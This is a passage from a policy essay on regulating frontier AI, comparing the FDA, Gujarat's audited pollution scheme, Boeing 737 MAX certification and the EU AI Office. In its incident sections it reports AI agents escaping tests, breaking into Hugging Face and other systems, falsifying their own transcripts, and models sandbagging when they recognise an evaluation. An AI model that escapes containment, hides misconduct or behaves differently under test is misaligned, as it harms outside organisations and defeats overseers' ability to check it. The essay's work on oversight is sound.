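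By 2025 the FDA had lost much of its protection. Staff cuts removed an estimated 15% of its employees, and political appointees overruled its reviewers. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, said that "the FDA as we've known it is finished". Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency was still short of staff in November 2026. That month the White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner, Heidi Overton, as support among Republican senators wavered (KSBY, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*, 2026).

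On 1 December Sara Brenner, an adviser to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., became acting commissioner of the FDA for the second time. Some analysts now expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026).

The FDA had over a century to build its reputation and still could not rely on it for protection. A new AI regulator will start with almost no reputation, so it needs legal protection from the start. Fixed terms for its leaders would help, as would a rule that anyone who overrules an examiner must publish the reasons. But a government determined to weaken the agency could still leave its posts empty.

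### Should AI models need approval?

Several people have proposed an FDA for AI, including the researcher Gary Marcus in testimony to Congress in 2023. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The company must run the tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

The veto gives the regulator great influence over the tests, because a company that ignores its standards can't sell its drug. The company will also need the same officials to approve its future products, so it has a reason to behave well even when its current drug is profitable. Both incentives would carry over to AI developers, which release one model after another. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, considers power over market entry essential to the FDA's effectiveness.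 It notes that the largest technology companies can treat an ordinary fine as a routine expense.

The limits of what the tests can establish are a more serious problem. Drug reviewers know most of the ways a drug can hurt people, such as liver damage, and have decades of data on how often each occurs. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of comparable knowledge and data on catastrophic AI risks is perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval.

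A drug trial supplies several things that model tests usually don't:

- **A comparison group.** Some patients get a placebo or an existing treatment, so reviewers can estimate what would have happened without the drug. They learn about benefits as well as harms. A safety test of a model measures only harms, which leaves the regulator with nothing to weigh them against.
- **A stable product.** The pill on sale is the pill from the trial. Users can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools after approval, and either change may alter the risk.
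- **A subject that can't recognise the test.** A patient's liver reacts to a drug in the same way inside a trial and outside it, but evaluation awareness can change how an AI model behaves.

Sample size alone does not solve this. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the rule of three puts the risk below about 1 in 1,000. If tests of an AI agent resemble real use, a developer can easily run 3,000 of them and get the same bound. But an agent that performs 10 million tasks a day could fail badly 10,000 times a day and still stay within that bound.

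Doctors' reports help the FDA catch a drug's rare harms after approval. If a drug causes liver failure, it injures one patient at a time, and the FDA can withdraw it after the first cases. But a single failure by an AI agent could affect many people at once, and nobody can recall a model whose files are already on thousands of private computers.

The FDA's follow-up has its own weaknesses. Companies often promise further studies in return for approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of 85 such promises for drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of them five years later. An AI regulator that approved models on similar conditions should let the approval lapse automatically if the developer did not meet them.

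Approval at the point of sale may also come too late. A failed drug on a shelf harms nobody, but a thief can copy an unreleased AI model, and its developer may already be using it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run. Such runs need so much computing power that a regulator could probably detect them. The AI Now Institute adds that a law would have to define the AI market, since a retailer like Walmart also builds AI systems for its own use.

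An AI agency should not copy how the FDA is funded. AI Now cites a 2022 estimate that company fees paid for 65% of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates the terms of these fees with the industry every five years and reports to companies on whether it met its deadlines. A levy fixed by law would raise money from AI developers without giving them a say over the agency's timetable.

A 2024 Supreme Court ruling also means that American courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. So Congress would need to spell out an AI regulator's authority more carefully than it once did for the FDA.

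Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval is impossible. The FDA started in 1906 with the power to remove bad products, gained its veto in 1938, and could not demand proof of effectiveness until 1962. AI rules could develop in the same way, beginning with registration and incident reports while researchers improve the tests. They acknowledge the danger that the worst harm might happen during this learning period. The FDA's two great expansions both followed disasters that killed and injured people but left the country able to pass a law afterwards.

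A limited form of approval could begin sooner. A regulator could refuse a release when a test shows a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a power company's network, and the developer can't show that its safeguards contain it. This wouldn't require proof that a model is safe in general. For models that pass, the regulator could copy the phases of drug trials, giving a few thousand monitored users access first, then more. Small failures would show up while few people were using the model. But phased access wouldn't catch a model that hid its intentions until it had wide access.

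## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: checking the checkers

Drug companies run their own trials, and the FDA employs reviewers to study the results. A regulator with fewer staff can make companies hire outside auditors instead, but then it sees only the auditors' reports, not their work. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a way to make such reports more honest in the Indian state of Gujarat.

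### Auditors chosen by the factories

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and send their findings to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

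The scheme's rules included sensible safeguards. Audit teams needed qualified staff and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could cancel the certificate of anyone who filed a false report. But officials thought the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Factory owners went to court to have the audits abolished because the regulator ignored the reports, but they lost.

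Judging by prices, many auditors weren't taking all the measurements. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost around 40,000. A factory could also hire a different auditor the next year if it disliked a report, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors get work.

### What the experiment changed

The researchers worked with the regulator and studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. They put about half in a treatment group at random. For two years, audits of these factories followed different rules:

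- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the rate, but the colleges arrived unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

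Towards the end, the colleges also took readings at some factories still under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings, but only 19% of the colleges', were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a made-up figure would attract little attention.

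Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new rules. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the factories under the new rules, so better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain the improvement.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner waste water. Part of this estimate comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping their readings shrinks it by a third to a half. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This fits how the regulator punished violations. When a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, officials usually threatened to close it or cut off its electricity. They seldom did so when the excess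 was less than half the limit, so factories slightly over the limit had little reason to cut pollution even when auditors reported it honestly.

The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the treatment factories got all of them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped. But each change probably also worked better because of the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If back-checks had been the only change, factories could still have looked for a lenient auditor.

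About 30% of the factories in each group filed no audit in a typical year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that the worst polluters were among them. An AI regulator would need to treat a missing audit as seriously as a bad one. The researchers also warn that two years is a short test, since the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors they check.

### Back-check rates and penalties

Even under the new rules, the regulator could not watch most audits. It didn't need to, because auditors did not know in advance which readings the colleges would repeat.

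Suppose that a false report is worth 20,000 rupees to an auditor, including a bribe and the laboratory work he skips. The regulator back-checks a share *q* of audits, a back-check exposes a false report with probability *d*, and an exposed auditor loses *L*. Lying doesn't pay when

*q* × *d* × *L* > 20,000

Withholding the fee for the false audit would not be enough. If 20% of audits are back-checked and every back-check of a false audit exposes it, the auditor would expect to lose only 0.2 × 45,000 = 9,000 rupees.

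Cancelling an auditor's certificate is a heavier penalty. Gujarat let each team audit up to 15 factories a year. If a team makes 5,000 rupees on each, losing its certificate for two years costs 15 × 2 × 5,000 = 150,000 rupees. With a 20% back-check rate, the expected loss from one false report is 0.2 × 150,000 = 30,000 rupees, which makes honest reporting more profitable. If the regulator halves the back-check rate to 10%, the expected loss falls to 15,000 rupees and lying becomes more profitable again, unless the regulator also raises the penalty, which can't exceed what the auditor has to lose.

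Under the old system, the regulator could already cancel certificates, but this severe penalty deterred few people because *q* was close to zero. With a 20% back-check rate, an auditor who lied about all 15 factories would have only a 3.5% chance (0.8¹⁵) of avoiding every back-check.

The actual experiment used milder penalties than this example. It set no penalty in the first year, and in the second year the highest and lowest pay differed by 17,500 rupees per audit. Auditors may still have feared losing their certificates once they knew that someone was checking their work.

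### Boeing's employees as certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further than Gujarat's old system by letting a manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered new flight-control software, MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

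The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, because manufacturers know their products better than officials do. It used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a programme that began in 2005, Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 representatives, who dealt with the FAA through Boeing's managers. The representatives decided on the FAA's behalf whether designs met its rules, while Boeing paid their salaries.

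The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that in 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the new plane's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, the agency had delegated 79 of 91. About 45 FAA staff oversaw all of Boeing's representatives, or one for every 33 representatives.

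Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, at the height of this work. Of those who replied, 39% said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. That year, one representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and how a faulty sensor would affect the system. Colleagues at Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the representative did not raise them with the FAA. Four others knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, which the pilot called "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA, though no rule required them to.

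Delegation also weakened the FAA's expertise. An international panel that reviewed the MAX's certification found that the FAA's Boeing office had 24 engineers, only six of them senior, and that some newer staff had little experience of judging whether aircraft were safe. The panel thought the engineers might have lacked the technical insight to assess the plane because they had been so little involved in the work. In any agency that delegates, staff can get worse at assessing because they do less of it, which gives managers a reason to delegate more.

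Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but the Transportation Department's inspector general reached similar conclusions. According to HSToday, he found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the arrangement did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in his report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*.

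American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating more than 10 million flights a year. Defenders of delegation could cite this record, which is far better evidence than a few years without a major AI incident. But most of those flights were on older designs, so the record gave little evidence of whether the system could catch a dangerous fault in a new one.

In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, three unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors warned that audits after certification would probably miss unsafe designs. The unions had an interest in keeping the work for their members, but the warning was reasonable. A back-check before approval would have had a better chance of catching the problem with MCAS. Checkers could have timed independent pilots as they responded to an MCAS fault in a simulator. But they would first have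 had to know that MCAS existed and was worth testing, and Boeing had played down its novelty partly to avoid closer scrutiny.

### Who should test AI models?

A government could test AI models itself, oversee private auditors, or do both. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looks for guidance in nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European, in fields ranging from aircraft and medical software to company accounts.

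An audit involves devising the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies did more of this work where mistakes could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, companies' claims were expensive to verify, or the evidence was sensitive. They were heavily involved in auditing aviation and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Errors in radio devices do less damage, and there are too many products for officials to test, so private auditors collect and judge the security evidence and officials check the auditors.

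Where those dangers are smaller, the choice depends more on who has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them cheaply. Private firms have an advantage when there are many audits to do, but there are few frontier developers, so a government could manage the most sensitive audits itself.

On this reasoning, public bodies should be directly involved in testing for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, especially when the testers need to examine a model's internal workings. Private auditors could check a company's management procedures, most of its security and its scores on standard benchmarks. The government would accredit these auditors and penalise bad work. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States might need hundreds of public employees for its share of the work. They scaled other agencies' staff to the AI industry's revenue, and they call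 the result a rough first estimate.

The comparison explicitly describes what governments do, not what works. It classes aviation as a field where public bodies are heavily involved in every step, yet the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites FAA data showing that in 2018 four manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The FAA kept the final decision, but company employees made most of the judgements behind it. A government that promised to regulate AI "like aviation" could end up heavily involved in every step, or could leave most of the judgements to the companies it regulates.

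The Boeing case also supports a recommendation that government AI institutes build their expertise by doing audits. Officials who have never tried to get a dangerous answer out of a model will struggle to tell a thorough private audit from a lazy one. Even a regulator that leaves most audits to private firms should therefore have its own staff do some of the back-checks, both to give them practice and to deter the firms from doing careless work.

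### Back-checking an AI audit

There seems to be no published trial of back-checks on AI audits, but one could work as follows. Suppose an audit firm reports that a new model can't break into a bank's network. After the firm files its report, the regulator picks the audit at random and sends in a second team to check it. For this to work, the developer must have kept the exact version of the model that the firm tested, since an updated one might behave differently. The firm must also have saved its prompts, software and full transcripts, along with a record of its computing limits.

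The second team starts by rerunning some of the firm's tests. A model's answers vary, so the team compares success rates rather than single answers. If the firm reported no break-ins in 200 attempts and the rerun produces 15, the firm has to explain the difference. This would catch the kind of cheating common in Gujarat, where auditors reported measurements they had probably never taken.

It would not catch a firm that honestly ran weak tests. To catch such a firm, the second team has to attack the network in its own way, before reading the firm's conclusions. If it gets in, the regulator knows that the model has the ability and that the audit was wrong, but not whether the firm was dishonest, careless or just less inventive. If the second team also fails, both teams may have missed the same method of attack, or the model may have recognised both tests and held back.

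In Gujarat the colleges could settle such questions because they measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same technology, and a reading of twice the limit meant the same thing whoever took it. But no instrument measures how dangerous an AI model is. The problem is worse when auditors judge a company's safety argument, because two competent people can read the same document and honestly disagree.

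This weakens deterrence more than it might seem. In the earlier example, suppose that back-checks expose only 60% of bad audits and wrongly condemn 20% of good ones. Cheating then raises the auditor's chance of punishment at each back-check by only 40 percentage points, so the expected cost of cheating falls from 30,000 rupees to

0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2) × 150,000 = 12,000

That is less than the 20,000 he gains. To deter him, the regulator would have to back-check more than a third of audits. An honest team with 15 clients would then face about five back-checks a year and have a two-in-three chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of at least one wrongful conviction, so few good auditors would stay in the business.

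An AI regulator should therefore reserve severe penalties for faults a second team can verify, such as invented results, missing transcripts or tests the firm never ran. It can also plant known faults in a model and see whether auditors find them. Bonuses for doing well on these checks should be small, because Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that large ones would draw auditors towards perfect records and away from the search for unfamiliar dangers. When two teams merely disagree, the regulator can ask both to explain their reasoning and then bring in a third team, without docking anyone's pay.

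Gujarat's other changes don't depend on having something as measurable as pollution. A regulator could assign auditors to AI developers and pay the auditors from a common fund, which would suit the outside auditors envisaged in the White House Accord and American state laws. Learning how a developer works takes time, so each assignment should probably last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial auditors. Random assignment would achieve less than it did in Gujarat, where the researchers assigned factories to 18 audit firms in the first year and 27 in the second. If only three firms can test a frontier model, a developer has a one in three chance of being assigned the most lenient one. The auditors would also know that they may want a job with the developer later.

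## The EU AI Office: oversight through documents and procedure

The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the AI Act, a 2024 law, against developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Like Gujarat's pollution regulator, it learns most of what it knows from documents that the regulated companies supply. The Gujarat regulator couldn't trust the audit reports it received and barely read them, but the AI Office has much stronger powers to check what companies submit.

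Enforcement of developers' duties began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Models already on sale when the duties took effect generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Before enforcement began, the office could make requests but could not compel developers to comply. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos before the company agreed in June.

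Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the safety unit has just over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. If they divided their time evenly among eight developers, each developer would get the equivalent of about five people. The Fed's teams at the eight largest American banks had 15 to 20 people each. A panel of 60 independent scientists, appointed in June 2026, also advises the office and can alert it to serious risks.

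### Duties and powers

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them (including by attacking them), reduce the risks of large-scale harm, secure the models and report serious incidents.

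The Act leaves the details of how to do this to a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign and use to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral have signed, but Meta has not. The Code's safety chapter calls for two main documents. In a safety framework, the company describes its general approach to assessing and controlling serious risks. In a model report, it gives the results for one model and argues that the model's risks are acceptable.

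*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. The office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require changes, up to withdrawing a model from the market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

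In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settled what an evaluation may involve. Officials can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces), and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off any logging of the officials' activity, which keeps the company from learning the test and training its next model to pass. The model may still detect that it is being tested, but officials are allowed to inspect and alter its internal state while it runs, which could help them tell whether it has.

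Parliament and member states amended the AI Act itself in the same month. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment, called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, but not the duties on general-purpose models. The amendment also gave the AI Office sole authority over products that a company builds on its own model. When officials investigate such a product, the EU AI Act's *Article 75a* lets them enter the company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms.

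These inspection powers have two important gaps. They cover products such as a chatbot but not the underlying model itself, for which the office has to rely on information requests and technical access. They also apply only to premises inside the EU, while the best-known frontier developers are American.

### One model's paperwork

Suppose that a developer which has signed the Code trains a model past the threshold and plans to sell it in Europe.

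| Stage | What the office receives | Evidence or description? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A notice that the model has passed the threshold | Description: the developer counts its own computing power |
| Planning | The safety framework | Description of what the company intends to do |
| Testing | Nothing yet | Neither |
| Release | The model report, with a few samples from each relevant test | Mostly description, with a little evidence |
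| Information request | Written answers and any records the office asks for | Depends on what it asks for |
| Evaluation | Access to the model | Evidence |

The framework has to name who at the company is responsible for managing serious risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers this one commitment in detail and includes a checklist. It distinguishes four responsibilities: owning a risk, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, overseeing them, and providing assurance that the arrangement works. An official can confirm from the framework that somebody holds each responsibility, but not whether the person in charge of oversight would delay a profitable release.

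Direct evidence first arrives with the model report. The Code asks for at least five randomly chosen samples of what went into the model and what came out of it in each relevant test. Five is very few. If an agent cheats in 2% of a large number of runs, the chance that five random transcripts include an example is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

With 200 transcripts it would be 98%. Five transcripts are more likely to reveal misconduct that is common. Mythos 5 went outside its limits in nine of AISI's 43 runs, so five transcripts drawn at random from those runs would have had a 71% chance of including at least one of the nine.

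The Code lets the office ask for more samples, and the office should do so routinely. It should also choose the runs itself, because otherwise it has to trust the developer's claim that they were drawn at random. The developer could first file a numbered list of every run, and officials could then pick numbers from it.

A company can answer an information request with evidence or with more description. The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says that developers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their extra duties. In the autumn the office sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*,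 the office asked the companies to list every case of a model breaching its containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed. The scientific panel contributed questions.

A company that never noticed an escape can honestly omit it when answering such a request. AISI discovered its own escaped agent only because somebody was watching the wider network. To judge how carefully a developer looks for escapes, an official would need monitoring records that also show when monitoring was off.

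Several campaign groups complain in an open letter, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The legal power to verify test results already exists, but in early December the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a report that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

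### Which incidents reached the office?

Developers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". Four cases from 2026 show how unevenly this has worked.

| Incident | What happened | Did the office hear of it from the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | OpenAI agents flooded a registry of software for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials | No |
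| Australian Medicare portal, June | An OpenAI agent took information without authorisation | OpenAI has not said |
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI agents escaped from a test and compromised part of a platform that hosts AI models | Yes |
| Three organisations, disclosed in July | An Anthropic model got into their systems during testing | Yes, before the public did |

The last answer comes from a Commission official quoted in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The official didn't say whether Anthropic had filed a formal report or just got in touch.

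The legal scholar Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, thinks unclear law may partly explain the silence about the other incidents. The Act calls an incident serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to somebody's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
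- serious harm to property or the environment.

Legislators wrote this definition for products such as medical software, before they added rules on general-purpose models, and they never adapted it. Around 1,200 OpenAI agents were involved in the Hugging Face incident. About 700 of them joined the attack, and some agents falsified their own transcripts, but nobody was hurt. Of the four results, only harm to property plausibly applies, and lawyers tend to read "property" as physical objects. On that reading, OpenAI had no duty to report.

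The Commission's guidelines are meant to close this gap by counting "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model", including cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration" of the model. A model that copies itself out of a secure system is the attacker, so the guidelines seem to cover attacks by models as well as attacks on them. The Code has similar wording, and signatories have five days to report such a breach. But neither document binds courts or makes clear whether near misses such as AISI's incident of July 2026 count.

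A second uncertainty is whether the Act covers the model at all. The Act applies to models that a developer has placed on the EU market and generally exempts research and testing before release. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Herbosch argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that a report then had to cover the internal model too. By the same reasoning, a developer might not have to tell the office about an attack that involved only internal models.

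The Commission may argue that an escape during research shows a failure to assess risk properly. Lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) think the research exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach. The Commission's reading fits the law's purpose better, because containment failures in the laboratory are the early warnings a regulator needs. But no court has ruled on the question, and a company deciding whether to report has to consider what a court would accept.

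Even a clear duty might not be enough, because a report can lead to a fine. Let *F* be the fine for the failure behind an incident and *C* an extra fine for hiding it. Suppose that a company which reports has a 50% chance of being fined, and that one which stays silent has a 10% chance of being found out and fined for both. Reporting is cheaper only if

0.5*F* < 0.1(*F* + *C*), so *C* > 4*F*

If the failure alone would justify a fine near the legal maximum, the Commission could hardly add a fine four times as large for concealment. But if companies that report face only a 10% chance of a fine, any extra penalty for concealment makes reporting cheaper than concealing. This supports creating a safe harbour like aviation's, which protects people who report their mistakes. The Code already states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and Herbosch suggests that the office also promise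 to treat companies that report everything as acting in good faith. Any such promise should exclude reckless conduct, or a company could take large risks and then protect itself by reporting afterwards.

### What a rising count would mean

If the Commission clarifies the definition, incident reports will probably increase immediately, even though no model has become more dangerous. They will also increase if companies monitor their agents better or become less afraid of reporting. An official who judged safety by the number of reports would see her own reforms as failures.

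The office could estimate the total number of incidents by comparing those that developers report with those that victims report. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose developers report 10 incidents in a year and victims report 20, with 2 incidents on both lists. Developers reported a tenth of the incidents that victims reported. If they also reported a tenth of all incidents, the total was 10 × 20/2 = 100. The next year developers report 30, victims report 16, and 6 are on both lists. The new estimate is 30 × 16/6 = 80, a fifth lower than the year before, even though developers' reports tripled.

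The estimates would be rough, since one more match in the first year would have cut the estimated total from 100 to 67. Big incidents are also likely to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. An escape that harms no outsider will never appear on the victims' list, so the office needs insiders to report such cases. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel the office has opened for whistleblowers who work with developers, and another for businesses that build on other companies' models.

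### Formal structure as ceremony

All this paperwork might make everybody involved look responsible while doing little for safety. In their 1977 paper *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt departments, job titles and procedures because legislators, professions and the public believe that a proper organisation has them. The standard explanation had been that these help to coordinate the work. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy and money, whether or not its work improves.

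Conformity matters most where outsiders can't easily judge results. A manufacturer with bad products loses customers even if its management is fashionable, but a school can keep its standing by employing certified teachers and following an approved curriculum, even if nobody knows what the pupils learned.

Official procedures may also get in the way of the actual work. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations deal with this by decoupling, or keeping the formal structure apart from the daily work. Managers avoid inspecting too closely, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. The structure becomes a ceremony that people value for being performed correctly.

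An AI developer could decouple by appointing a risk committee and publishing a framework while its engineers work as before. The AI Office faces a similar temptation, since it can show legislators that every model report arrived on time. Both would then benefit from treating the documents as sufficient. The Commission's promise of "increased trust" for companies that sign the Code is uncomfortably close to the assumption of good faith that Meyer and Rowan describe.

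Michael Power, a professor of accounting, applied related ideas to inspection in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. Audits had spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s, including to hospitals and universities. Auditors couldn't examine all the work, so they increasingly examined each organisation's own system for controlling it. Such an audit reassures people but may reveal little about the quality of the work. Power called these audits rituals of verification, and observed that when one fails, people usually demand more auditing.

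Besides decoupling, Power described the danger that the audit takes over the work, much as citations did at OSHA. At an AI developer, researchers might spend their time on tests that produce a tidy table for the model report and stop looking for dangers nobody has named. This would be harder to notice than decoupling, because the staff would be following the framework sincerely.

Both works explain how empty procedure survives better than they show how common it is. A careful company and a ceremonial one may both have complete paperwork, so a more useful test is whether the documents ever change what somebody does. The AI Office's short record on this is mixed. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave it documents. Constantin reports that the office judged them insufficient and demanded more, which an agency that cared only about form would not do. But there seems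 to be no public case of a model report leading the office to delay or restrict a model. In September a Commission spokesman, quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and mentioned that the Commission could even recall models, but it has not yet done so.

### What procedure is good for

Even when nobody can measure how procedure affects accidents, it can have other benefits, such as equal treatment. Most of the companies with the most capable models are American, and the EU fined large technology companies billions of euros in the week before enforcement began, according to Fortune (2026). The office will have to respond to the charge that it is protecting European rivals. This will be easier if Mistral has to answer the same questions as OpenAI and anyone reviewing the files can confirm that it did.

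The policy on signatories complicates this, because companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, can expect more numerous and detailed requests for information. The extra requests are defensible if they collect what signatories have already supplied, but much less so if they punish a company for declining to sign a voluntary document.

The Commission's procedures also create a record of its reasons that a court can review. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and give access to the documents behind them. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers over the previous 12 months. The EU's Court of Justice can review a decision to impose a fine. Judges can check whether the Commission considered the evidence and answered the company's objections, even though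 they may not be able to tell whether a model is dangerous. The lack of such a record hurt the American nuclear regulator after Davis-Besse.

These safeguards take time, and a developer may release a new model before a case about the old one ends. To address this, the July rules let the Commission keep a model off the market in urgent cases before opening proceedings, if it has preliminary evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

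The best answer to Meyer and Rowan is that even ceremonial documents can become important years later. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, reviewers could use the files to establish month by month what supervisors had known. The Code requires signatories to keep old versions of a model's documentation for ten years after release. If a model causes a disaster, investigators can compare what the developer told the office with what its engineers were writing to one another. A company that must put a claim in writing also has more to fear from making a false one, even if nobody checks it that year.

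Gasser and colleagues add that rules about procedure stay useful longer than fixed measures. They want a regulator to specify who takes part in a decision and what counts as evidence of harm, so that the review can continue when a particular metric stops working. They also warn against mistaking the Act's neat risk categories for complete knowledge. The Code mostly follows this advice, since it lets developers choose many of their own tests and thresholds, but this also allows a developer to choose undemanding ones and document them perfectly.

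Fair procedure may help companies accept losing a case, but politicians want to see action. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has already complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. After a disaster, a complete file would not protect the office for long if it showed that the office had neither approved of nor objected to anything.

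The office could make its procedure more than a formality by back-checking a random sample of the claims it receives, as the engineering colleges did with Gujarat's audits. Each check would involve reading all the transcripts behind a result or rerunning the test. If a check took two people three weeks, ten of the office's safety staff working 44 weeks a year could test about 70 claims. The Act allows full evaluations mainly when a developer's information is insufficient or a systemic risk needs investigating, so most checks would have to start with a request for transcripts.

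## The United States: voluntary audits, state laws and plans for a regulator

The AI Office's best-known targets are American companies, but no American agency has comparable powers over them. Federal officials test the models that companies choose to share. A few states have passed laws on safety documents and audits, and six companies have promised the White House to hire auditors by the end of December 2026. Several people have published plans for a proper regulator, though the Supreme Court has made it hard to protect one from the president.

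### Federal testing under private rules

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory. Like AISI, it depends on developers' cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets companies show their most cyber-capable models to national security agencies during a voluntary 30-day window before release. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

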